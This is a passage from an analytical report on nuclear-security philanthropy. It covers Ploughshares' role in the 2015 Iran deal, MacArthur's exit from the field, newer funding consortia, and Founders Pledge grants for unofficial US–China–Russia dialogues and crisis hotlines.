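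Her count can't show whether the grant had a subtler effect. About 61 per cent of the voices were favourable, but that might reflect the balance of opinion among the specialists reporters usually call. A comparison with a broadcaster with no Ploughshares grant would be a better test.

Jensen was much more critical of NPR's failure to tell listeners about the money. Many experts from groups that Ploughshares funded had praised the agreement on air without any mention of the connection. Ploughshares' president, Joseph Cirincione, appeared in a March 2015 story that did not disclose the grant. NPR's August story on the lobbying described AIPAC and J Street but left out Ploughshares.

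NPR's safeguards partly explain these failures. NPR kept its reporters from knowing much about its funders so that the reporters would feel no pressure to please them, but reporters who don't know about a grant can't disclose it. Poynter (2017) reported that NPR later made its editors responsible for checking monthly lists of funders and adding disclosures. Jensen had suggested that NPR also consider refusing grants tied to specific, highly controversial subjects.

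Jensen also corrected part of NPR's first response. Mike Pompeo, a Republican congressman who opposed the agreement, had told the Associated Press that NPR refused to interview him, and NPR had said it had no record of his requests. Jensen found that NPR had booked him for an interview in August 2015 and then cancelled it. Days later, NPR interviewed Senator Charles Schumer, a leading Democrat who had just come out against the agreement. Jensen considered this the more important story.

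### What the campaign changed in Congress

Ploughshares gives most of the credit for the agreement to the Obama administration and its allies in Congress. It claims a decisive role only in the last stage, where it believes its network's advocacy "helped make the difference between triumph and defeat".

Democrats and their independent allies held 46 Senate seats, so Obama could lose 12 of their votes and still have the 34 he needed to sustain a veto. Only four of them voted against him, and no Republican voted for him. The remaining 42 were one more than the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster, which prevents a final vote. They filibustered the resolution to reject the agreement, and it never reached Obama's desk.

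If two more Senate Democrats had defected, Obama would probably have had to use his veto. To override the veto and block the agreement, opponents would have needed nine more defections instead of two, as well as two-thirds of the House. A well-organised coalition may well have kept two senators on side, but it is much less likely to have kept nine.

Democrats had many other reasons to support the agreement. Obama telephoned undecided members from his holiday home. According to an Associated Press report quoted by WBUR, many Democrats resented being cast as anti-Israel and lectured by Netanyahu in Congress, and pressing them harder could have backfired on AIPAC. The Brookings article attributes the result to the opponents' failure to offer a credible alternative. Even Smith conceded that Rhodes might be giving Ploughshares too much credit, since presidents usually get their way in foreign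 affairs.

The opponents' results also cast doubt on how much the supporters' campaign mattered. Opponents spent at least $14.5 million on television and won over at most four Democratic senators, some of whom might have opposed the agreement anyway. If that much advertising changed so few votes, the supporters' smaller budget may not have changed many either. But the two campaigns may have cancelled each other out, in which case the opponents would have done better if Ploughshares had stayed out. Senators also watch each other, so a few early defections might have led to more. Ploughshares' account of its victory describes August town hall meetings where supporters outnumbered opponents, but it doesn't name any lawmaker who changed position.

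Ploughshares and its critics both had reasons to make the campaign look powerful. Ploughshares needed to raise money, and the critics wanted to show that the public had been misled. Most plausibly, the coalition made it politically safer for some Democrats to support President Obama and may have saved him from having to use a veto. It probably did not decide whether the agreement survived.

### From the withdrawal in 2018 to the war of 2026

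International inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done what the agreement required, and sanctions relief began. Cirincione wrote later that year that "we have stopped a bomb, stopped a new war". By then Donald Trump, who had threatened to tear up the agreement, had won the presidency.

Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) lists a coalition to preserve the Iran nuclear agreement as one of three it was leading. But in May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States, which did not require a vote in Congress, and restored the sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and eventually enriched uranium close to weapons grade. Ploughshares was still making grants to defend the agreement in 2019. It also gave $390,000 in emergency grants to six organisations after a confrontation that Cirincione said the country had dodged "for now".

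The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and went to war with Iran in late February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran agreed on a preliminary deal to end the fighting. The draft terms required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran then said it would not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran had shipped out tons of uranium under the 2015 agreement, but in November 2026 it was still refusing to send its uranium abroad, International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported.

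Nobody can know whether the agreement would have prevented the war if the United States had stayed in it, and some of its most important limits were due to expire after 15 years anyway. But the way Obama secured the agreement made it easy to undo. Because it was not a treaty, it needed only 34 Democratic senators to survive, and the next president could abandon it on his own. The Nunn–Lugar Act, by contrast, passed the Senate with 86 votes, and its programme continued under presidents of both parties and was still running 25 years later.

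The campaign probably could not have won broader support in 2015. A treaty needs 67 Senate votes, so at least 21 Republicans would have had to back it. In August, Jeff Flake of Arizona announced that he would vote against the agreement, and the campaign lost what Davis described as perhaps its only chance of winning even one Republican. Ploughshares' realistic choice was between an agreement with one party's support and no agreement.

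Still, a donor could have allowed for the risk at the time. A presidential election was little more than a year away, and Republican candidates were promising to scrap the agreement. If a donor thought there was an even chance that one of them would win and keep that promise, a 15-year limit could be expected to last only about eight years, before counting any later elections. Iran actually observed the limits for about three and a half years. That may still have been worth $12 million if the campaign was decisive, but it is far less than Ploughshares claimed when it announced it had stopped a war.

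Davis described the coalition as made up of antiwar and progressive organisations. These partners suited a campaign that needed only Democratic votes, but few had any influence over the Republican administration that took office in 2017.

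## MacArthur's departure from nuclear security

In 2015, the year of the Iran agreement, the MacArthur Foundation greatly expanded its goal to getting every country to stop producing the materials needed for nuclear weapons and eliminate its stockpiles. MacArthur spent about $100 million on this in less than six years. It then decided to leave nuclear security, although it had made grants in the field since 1984 and become its largest private funder.

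### The Big Bet

The programme was one of four that MacArthur called Big Bets. The others dealt with climate change, criminal justice and Nigeria. Each had a time limit and a midpoint review, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so MacArthur targeted these materials. Its theory of change had three stages. Grants would first produce workable policy ideas, keep rival countries talking and strengthen the organisations that work on nuclear policy. By 2025 these gains would help stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, rules and habits that restrain countries' nuclear programmes. By 2030 governments would negotiate an agreement to stop making weapons-usable material and eliminate their existing stocks.

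The plan ran into trouble within a year, when Donald Trump won the presidency after promising to abandon some of the agreements it depended on. In 2017 MacArthur's board put more money into protecting the existing regime, and the foundation hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate the programme. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues at ORS Impact (2020) reported in *Nuclear Challenges* that, despite the added money, the foundation kept the same methods and expected the same results. They also noted that the 2025 date was based on the assumption that stabilising the regime would take the full term of any supportive president elected in 2020.

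### The 2020 evaluation

ORS Impact examined 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, that MacArthur made to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. From May 2019 the evaluators interviewed grantees, government officials and other experts, and surveyed grantees and other funders. They also read grant reports and tracked stockpiles of nuclear material. One subcontractor analysed what members of Congress said publicly about nuclear weapons, and another scored their legislative records over six Congresses.

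These methods were better at showing what grantees had done than what difference it had made. For some results in American weapons policy, the evaluators' only evidence was a survey of the grantees. They acknowledged that they could not easily separate MacArthur's contribution from other influences, so they looked for explanations supported by several kinds of evidence.

Gienapp and colleagues sorted gains into three kinds. A palliative gain slows a decline, a stabilising gain keeps the situation from getting worse, and a transformative gain improves it. MacArthur needed transformative gains to reach its goal, but most of the progress on the nuclear regime was palliative. For example, after the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, grantees tried to keep European governments committed to it. One grantee thought MacArthur had stepped in because a slow collapse of the agreement was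 better than a quick one. Other grantees kept unofficial talks with Russians going when the US and Russian governments were hardly discussing nuclear weapons. A representative of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, had asked for one of these dialogues.

MacArthur also paid for 18 fellows to work in Congress, nine in each chamber. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. But an office that already cares about nuclear policy is more likely to want a nuclear fellow, and the evaluators could not tell how much the fellows had changed. Nuclear issues still made up less than 1 per cent of what members of Congress said in public.

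The evaluators found clearer results in work on nuclear materials. They gave four examples of policy changes to which grantees had contributed.

In 2000 the United States agreed with Russia to dispose of 34 tons of surplus plutonium, and later began building a plant in South Carolina that would turn half of it into reactor fuel. MacArthur grantees argued for years that the plan was dangerous and proposed other ways to dispose of the plutonium. The US government closed the project in 2018.

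American naval submarines run on highly enriched uranium. MacArthur grantees persuaded some members of Congress to fund research on low-enriched fuel, despite resistance from the navy. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019.

Japan has a large stockpile of plutonium extracted from spent reactor fuel. A grantee saw that a nuclear agreement between Japan and the United States would be open to renegotiation in 2018, and began pressing both governments to reduce the stockpile. In July 2018, Japan's government publicly recognised for the first time that the stockpile needed to be reduced. A later policy statement by its Atomic Energy Commission included some of the grantee's recommendations.

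**Storage in Finland.** Grantees contributed to Finland's work on long-term storage for nuclear material.

The evidence for the grantees' influence is strongest in the submarine case, because congressional staff confirmed it. The evidence is weaker for the South Carolina plant, whose projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014. That increase alone might have ended the project. The government later planned to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site, and critics of the plant had feared that kind of use.

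None of these cases brought a worldwide agreement much closer. The evaluators looked for a "line of sight", meaning a clear likelihood that progress so far would lead to MacArthur's goals, and did not find one for 2025 or 2030. The United States had left the Iran agreement, a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights. Talks on a treaty to stop the production of weapons material had stalled, and it was unclear whether grantees could restart them. Gienapp and colleagues thought the political climate, gaps in their data or gaps in MacArthur's theory might explain the lack of progress. They saw no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 unless both the politics and the strategy changed.

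### The argument over leaving

MacArthur decided to leave nuclear security after a review in late 2020 and told its grantees in February 2021. Writing for the foundation in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explained that they could not see how it would reach its ambitious goals in the time available.

Many of its grantees thought this was a reason to choose different goals. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the foundation had not moved its money to nuclear work with better prospects. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, argued in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur had set a test it was bound to fail. He wrote that problems like nuclear weapons need constant management. In his view, the foundation had really been betting on preventing nuclear war, and had won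 that bet every year. He blamed its departure on changing fashions and new leadership.

Both had a financial interest in MacArthur's grants. The foundation was giving the Arms Control Association $400,000 in core support when the association's annual budget was $1.6 million, and had funded Krepon's centre and one of his books. But the foundation's own summary of the evaluation supports part of their case. There, MacArthur stated that ORS Impact had not assessed the wider nuclear field or its grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings more broadly would be "a misuse of this report". The evaluation could therefore justify closing the Big Bet, but not leaving the field. To justify leaving, MacArthur would have had to compare other nuclear grants with whatever it planned to fund instead, which ORS Impact did not do.

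Krepon's own test is too easy to pass, since a year can go by without a nuclear war whether or not the grants helped. James McKeon, who makes nuclear grants at Carnegie Corporation of New York, acknowledged this problem in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, saying one could call every day without nuclear use a success, "but, of course, we want to be more specific than that".

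There are also reasonable arguments for leaving. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that a foundation has to end programmes if it wants to change with the times and support new grantees. The evaluators found weak results on eliminating nuclear materials, a goal critics could dismiss as unrealistic, but they also found little evidence that policy research and unofficial dialogue were making the nuclear regime more stable. Most nuclear funders pay for that kind of work, and most of them want a more stable regime.

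Later interviews pointed the same way. In *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Onderco (2025) reported on more than 40 Carnegie-funded conversations with researchers, campaigners and funders. His answer to whether civil society had directly reduced the risk that someone will use a nuclear weapon was "not really". Interviewees connected with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons were delighted with their influence, although the treaty has not led to any disarmament. Those who worked on arms control in the United States and western Europe were mostly disappointed. Their disappointment is somewhat credible because they had no obvious reason to understate their success. Onderco thought civil society had done better at bringing new people and ideas into the debate.

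However, the grants produced these weak results under an administration hostile to arms control. MacArthur said in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions* that its grantees were having a deep impact but that it could reach its goals only under the right political conditions. Those conditions improved just as the foundation was leaving. Joe Biden won the presidency two months after ORS Impact finished its report. In February 2021, the month MacArthur announced its decision, the United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The evaluators had feared the treaty would lapse.

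The improvement did not last. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and New START expired in February 2026. MacArthur was right that the regime would not be stable by 2025, so it had good reason to end the Big Bet. The evidence it published gives less support for leaving the field entirely. Palliative work may be most valuable when conditions are getting worse, and nobody had measured how much worse they would have been without the grants.

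### Funders that left earlier

MacArthur was not the first large funder to leave. Onderco writes that by the 1990s the W. Alton Jones Foundation and the Ford Foundation saw few opportunities for charity to bring about major changes in nuclear policy. The Hewlett Foundation ran a Nuclear Security Initiative from 2007 to 2014. *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, an evaluation of the programme, lists three grantees that the programme treated as close partners: the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ($4.5 million), Ploughshares ($3.3 million) and Stanford University ($3 million). Onderco attributes Hewlett's and MacArthur's departures to a lack of measurable progress on policy.

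Such a judgement depends heavily on when a funder makes it. Hewlett's initiative ended the year before the Iran agreement, which was probably the field's biggest success of the decade and which Hewlett had supported through grants to Ploughshares. A review at the end of 2014 would have missed the agreement, one in late 2015 would have counted it as a triumph, and one in 2019 would have noted that the United States had withdrawn from it.

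MacArthur was about to increase its nuclear grants when Hewlett left the field, but no funder of similar size remained to do the same when MacArthur left.

### The last $30 million

MacArthur phased out its funding through a final "capstone" programme, which spent another $30 million on 52 grants and ended in 2024. Chang and colleagues said the programme would focus less on particular policies and more on strengthening the field. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that the evaluators interviewed 68 people over 20 months and rated the programme's four main parts.

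| Aim | Grants | Recipients | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Give flexible support to leading organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |

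The "good" rating is generous, because fewer than half of the ten leading organisations had replaced any of MacArthur's funding, though all had taken steps to raise money. Most worried about whether they could carry on as before, and a couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis. Some grantees did use their last awards to secure longer-lasting support. One persuaded an individual donor to match its grant, and another proposed an endowment to pay for a permanent fellowship.

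MacArthur's departure also worked against its funding of efforts to bring in new people, because it withdrew money that might have kept them employed. Grantees introduced 33 new policies and practices on diversity and inclusion during the programme, but a few observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

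The capstone did not allow enough time for research. Grantees built a more varied network of scholars to question deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attack, but they were still working on much of the new scholarship when the evaluation ended. Grantees and outside experts agreed that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed. MacArthur's staff, who had ended the programme earlier than they originally intended, concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start and tell grantees clearly what will happen.

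### Nuclear funding after 2023

In June 2022 Toma, a longtime adviser to peace and security funders, estimated that MacArthur's departure would leave a gap of $5 million a year from 2024. Longview Philanthropy had announced a nuclear programme and expected to give about $10 million a year, compared with MacArthur's $15 million. The gap may have been larger, at about $7.5 million a year, because MacArthur's $100.8 million over five years and nine months averages about $17.5 million a year.

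Toma's forecast implied total funding of about $42 million a year. Longview's figure of about $45 million for 2026 suggests that new donors have replaced most of the money in cash terms. But the two estimates may not cover the same grants, and neither shows whether the organisations that lost MacArthur's support received any of the new money.

Carnegie is now the largest private funder of nuclear security, but it has historically given much less than MacArthur. It has given about $180 million since 1983, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). MacArthur had given $460 million over three decades before the Big Bet began, according to *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation's page about the closed programme. The Big Bet and the capstone bring MacArthur's total to about $590 million, more than three times Carnegie's.

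In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) gives the initial commitment as up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. The members planned to distribute the money over two years, at a rate of up to about $5 million a year, less than a third of what MacArthur had been spending. They might have spent some of it on nuclear work even without the consortium. Carl Robichaud, who moved from Carnegie to run Longview's nuclear programme, nevertheless told Axios that people might look back on this as the time when the field revived.

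Longview helped fund ten of the twelve projects in the consortium's first round, and Carnegie helped fund eight. Carnegie's share of that round, about $3 million, is also part of the $8.2 million it announced on the same day in January 2026. With that $3 million counted only once, the new grants that day came to about $10.7 million.

The money also goes to different subjects. Three of the twelve projects deal with nuclear weapons in space, while only one, an estimate of China's stocks, is mainly about the materials MacArthur wanted to eliminate. Carnegie had already awarded another $3.2 million in October 2025 for research on how technologies such as AI affect nuclear risk.

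One of those October grants gave the Arms Control Association and two partners $500,000 to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The grant is larger than the core support MacArthur was giving the association in 2021, but it does not fully replace that support because three organisations share it and it pays for only one project.

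Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible" loss of experts. So far the evidence for this comes mainly from what grantees told the capstone evaluators. The consortium's nearly 500 applications show that many people still want to work on nuclear risk, but not how many of them are experienced specialists. Toma also saw MacArthur's exit as an opportunity for some groups to merge or close, which she thought they should do. In her view, some funders had kept weak organisations on "life-support" for years with too little money to do good work.

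The consortium has since gained a fifth named member, the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, and opened a second call for proposals in April 2026. The call offers grants of $50,000 to $1 million, with most decisions expected in late autumn or winter. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) warns that general capacity-building is unlikely to be funded unless applicants can explain how it will reduce nuclear risk. It also limits overheads, such as rent and accounting, to 15 per cent of a grant.

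## Small grants for unofficial diplomacy and crisis hotlines

Founders Pledge, one of the consortium's members, also runs its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. By the end of 2025 it had granted about $3.6 million in total from the fund, less than MacArthur's Big Bet spent in an average quarter. It also advises outside donors, who have paid for some larger projects directly. Much of this money has gone to unofficial talks between Americans and their Chinese and Russian counterparts.

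### Why a small fund concentrates on the great powers

The fund's managers believe rivalry between the great powers makes several risks worse. Governments that distrust each other may race to build AI, expand their nuclear arsenals and suspect each other's biological research. A donor with a few million dollars can't pay for defences against all these dangers but may be able to influence the governments that can. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* adds that a dialogue can reach officials in several countries at once, including China, where foreign donors often can't fund policy research or advocacy directly.

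Few other donors pay for such talks. Founders Pledge estimates that dialogues involving the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, so that would pay for between 3 and 40 sessions. In 2025 the fund gave about $930,000 to six projects on what it calls diplomatic channels.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Talks between Americans, Chinese and Russians on nuclear weapons and strategy |
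| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI with experts from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI and on AI's biological risks |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on advanced AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for US officials on existing US–China talks |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Contacts between nuclear experts from rival states |

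If all six count, this small fund supplied between a quarter and nearly all of the philanthropic money for such talks. The estimate may therefore be too low, or it may use a narrower definition. But even $10 million a year would be tiny compared with what donors spend on AI risk.

Founders Pledge also claims to fill gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely associated with particular actors. Independence could matter in talks with China because participants may suspect a foreign donor of running an influence campaign. Founders Pledge itself advises that the money should ideally come from neutral countries. However, its members are technology entrepreneurs and it often works with larger American funders, so Chinese participants may not see it as much more neutral than those funders. The fund's large unspent balance would let it respond quickly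 to a crisis, but doesn't show how often it has done so.

### What four grants bought

In September 2023 a donor advised by Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, for US–China talks on nuclear weapons. The institute's long-running dialogue had stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew government funding in 2019. It resumed in March 2024, when about half a dozen American scholars and former officials met for two days in Shanghai with a Chinese delegation that included retired military officers.

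According to *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2024), the Chinese delegates said their country would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan because it could win a conventional war there. They also said China still had a policy of never using nuclear weapons first and did not want as many as the United States has. The Pentagon had concluded five months earlier that China would consider using nuclear weapons if defeat over Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule.

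Such assurances are weak evidence, since a government would offer them whether or not they were true. One Chinese delegate said something less reassuring but possibly more useful, citing studies suggesting that too few of China's weapons would survive an American first strike. That concern may be a motive for China's build-up, and American analysts can check this explanation against the weapons China is building. The delegates would not discuss the build-up in detail.

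Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* credits the grant with rescuing a dialogue that "faced collapse due to funding gaps". The grant probably did make the Shanghai meeting possible, although the pandemic also helps explain the five-year break. The grant's effect on policy is unknown. The American organiser, David Santoro, was preparing a private report for the US government. Formal nuclear talks had resumed briefly in November 2023 but had since stalled again.

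The largest of the four grants has the least public evidence of results. In January 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank separate from Carnegie Corporation, received $2,504,000 to launch a project called "Averting Armageddon". Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists this as another grant that outside donors funded on Founders Pledge's advice. Part of the money was for talks among Americans, Chinese and Russians. Founders Pledge's later accounts of its impact report no results from the project. The talks may have gone well in private, but outside donors cannot tell whether the grant is worth repeating.

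Global Shield, an organisation that presses governments to prepare for global catastrophes, received $550,000 from the fund and six Founders Pledge members. In September 2024 it held a meeting where members of Congress, disaster officials and researchers discussed how to carry out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a US law. The research organisation RAND then published an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and the Department of Homeland Security used it for its own report to Congress.

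Founders Pledge says in its fundraising appeal that Global Shield drove action in Congress that led to RAND's assessment. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* says only that the assessment came out after the meeting. This weaker claim is more believable because the law was already in force and RAND was represented at the meeting. Founders Pledge also says that Global Shield worked with Congress to require a review of the plans for keeping the government running in a disaster. That is a better candidate for a real success because the congressional staff who wrote the requirement could confirm or deny it.

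Open Philanthropy also supported Global Shield, recommending $2.32 million over two years, more than four times as much as Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge may have helped the organisation survive long enough to attract the larger donor, or Open Philanthropy might have rescued it anyway.

The fourth grant, $429,000, paid for a new forum at the US National Academy of Sciences called the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks. Current and former policymakers had complained to Founders Pledge that nobody had an overview of the many unofficial dialogues, so some dialogues duplicated each other and some subjects went undiscussed. Founders Pledge and the academy designed the Conclave to bring organisers and officials together twice a year.

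Officials could use such a forum to compare what Chinese participants say in different meetings, which might expose a coordinated attempt to mislead them. But the grant could have paid for one to four more dialogue sessions, a large sum to spend on coordination in such a small field. Founders Pledge reports that the Conclave has since attracted other funders, but has not published an example of a dialogue that changed because of the Conclave.

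### How unofficial talks might reduce risk

In theory, experts from rival countries meet, learn something about the other side's fears or plans, and brief officials at home. The officials compare this information with other intelligence and revise their estimate of the danger. Their government then makes a less aggressive decision than it otherwise would have. The talks achieve nothing if the information is wrong, never reaches an official or doesn't affect the decision.

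Founders Pledge uses the Soviet biological weapons programme to illustrate the potential benefit of unofficial diplomacy. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme and later defected, saw continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as evidence that the Americans had a secret programme too. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Meetings between scientists might have eased Soviet suspicion, though officials who expected deception could have dismissed anything the Americans told them.

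Governments can use unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, to test a proposal that would embarrass them if it were rejected in public. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council at the time, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the administration used Track II dialogues to suggest at what level and on which subjects the talks might resume. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and the two presidents agreed to restart the talks in 2023. Beran is about to lead an organisation that runs such dialogues, but she was describing decisions she took part in as an official.

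In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States would attack in the South China Sea before its presidential election. A former US defence policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials were worried enough to send signals through Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues, and that the warning reached the Pentagon's leaders. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, then called his Chinese counterpart on the official defence hotline and reportedly said he would call ahead of time if the United States were going to attack.

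People who attend unofficial talks may later enter government already knowing the subject and their counterparts. From the 1970s, the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman ran private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians, and many participants became official negotiators. Henry Kissinger went to several meetings of Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1967, two years before he became national security adviser, a Czechoslovak contact told him that the Soviet Union feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Founders Pledge doubts that this tip was decisive, because any competent adviser might have noticed the opportunity.

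**Building trust.** Organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more freely over drinks. Founders Pledge concludes that good hotels, business-class flights and several years of meetings with the same people may be worth paying for. The organisers and participants who gave this advice benefit from such spending, so a funder might want other evidence. One large review of psychological research found that contact between groups is associated with less prejudice, but the average correlation was about -0.2, so contact accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation. Founders Pledge doesn't rely on this research because prejudice may have little to do with conflicts between states.

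Unofficial talks can also preserve contacts when a government loses interest in diplomacy. If a new president ends official negotiations on a dangerous technology, the officials who lose their jobs can join the unofficial talks and continue the work until another president wants to resume it. This depends on participants from both sides keeping their access to their governments, and the Iranians in the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's dialogue lost much of theirs after an election.

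Founders Pledge considers the strongest theory to be that dialogues draw leaders' attention to a danger they have overlooked. It acknowledges that a closed, authoritarian state seems a poor place to try this, but Evangelista found that the Soviet system sometimes helped reformers, because an idea that won over the general secretary could prevail even if the military strongly opposed it. China also concentrates power in a general secretary, though Founders Pledge regards the comparison as very uncertain.

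### Hotlines and unanswered calls

A hotline is meant to help leaders prevent, limit and end wars. Before a war, they can use it to explain an accident or deny that they are preparing to attack. If fighting starts, they can tell the other side which targets or weapons they intend to avoid, and propose terms for stopping. The last two uses matter most in a nuclear war, but nobody has tested them in one, and existing lines might not survive it.

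Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and used it dozens of times during the Cold War. The United States and China agreed on a presidential line in 1998 and a defence line in 2008. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe how rarely these arrangements have worked in a crisis:

| Year | Crisis | China's response |
|---|---|---|
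| 1999 | US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and a US spy plane collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador's call |
| 2022 | Pelosi visited Taiwan | US defence leaders could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US military shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused a call on the defence line |

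The 2020 call about an election-season attack is the main success. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because its leaders thought an attack might be imminent. After the balloon incident, by contrast, the Chinese defence ministry complained that Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

Part of the problem is organisational. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* explains that a call requires notification, agreement and scheduling before anyone speaks, with up to 48 hours allowed for a response. By comparison, an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Chinese officers also can't speak for the government until its leaders have decided what to say, and the current defence minister does not sit on the commission that controls the armed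 forces.

Chinese leaders also have reasons not to answer. They suspect that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to fly and sail closer to China, since it could use the line to calm things down after an accident. Freeman and McFarland compare this to the worry that seat belts make drivers go faster. Refusing a call also shows displeasure and puts pressure on the caller. China does accept some hotlines, such as those its brigade and battalion commanders on the disputed border with India have for immediate use.

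China Brief concludes that silence from Beijing means its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. This fits the calls of 2020 and 2023, but relying on it would be risky. Leaders can misjudge a crisis, and outsiders have little evidence of what Beijing's leaders feared beyond whether they answered the phone.

Philanthropists can pay for talks about why China leaves hotline calls unanswered and for research on better designs, though they can't install a hotline between governments themselves. Another telephone line would do little good if China still didn't answer. Christian Ruhl, who used to manage the Founders Pledge fund, proposed a text-only line that would let an official acknowledge a message without replying to it, which even an officer with no authority to negotiate might be able to do. Text would also give leaders time to think, which was one reason the first Washington–Moscow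 line used teleprinters. A text line would not help if Beijing were staying silent deliberately as a signal.

### Evidence from Pugwash

Supporters of unofficial diplomacy cite Pugwash more than any other example. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and the Soviets objected to inspectors on their territory. Scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes", that could record tremors without inspectors present. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

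Governments never used the black boxes. The scientists had set out to solve the problem of verifying a ban on underground tests, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided it by leaving those tests legal. The proposal may still have helped to get deadlocked negotiations moving, as Founders Pledge argues.

Pugwash may have had more influence inside the Soviet Union. Evangelista found that the Soviet government kept even basic figures on the military balance so secret that Soviet moderates relied on foreign contacts for them. Scholars have also traced how arguments against missile defences passed from Western scientists to their Soviet colleagues, and then to the leaders who agreed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In the years before that treaty, Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist who worked with Ford on its university centres, ran a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament.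 Some scientists attended both Pugwash and Doty's group, so it is difficult to divide the credit between the two.

These cases give funders reason to think that unofficial talks can matter, but don't show how often they do. Historians write about Pugwash because treaties followed, and pay less attention to dialogues that led nowhere. Founders Pledge admits that self-promotion makes many of the claims about such talks difficult to evaluate. Its own examples include unofficial US–Iran talks, whose part in the 2015 nuclear agreement is doubtful.

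In a statistical study of many mediation attempts, the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompanied it. Founders Pledge calls this weak evidence because unofficial mediators may choose easier conflicts, and governments that want peace may welcome more talks of every kind.

### US–China talks on AI

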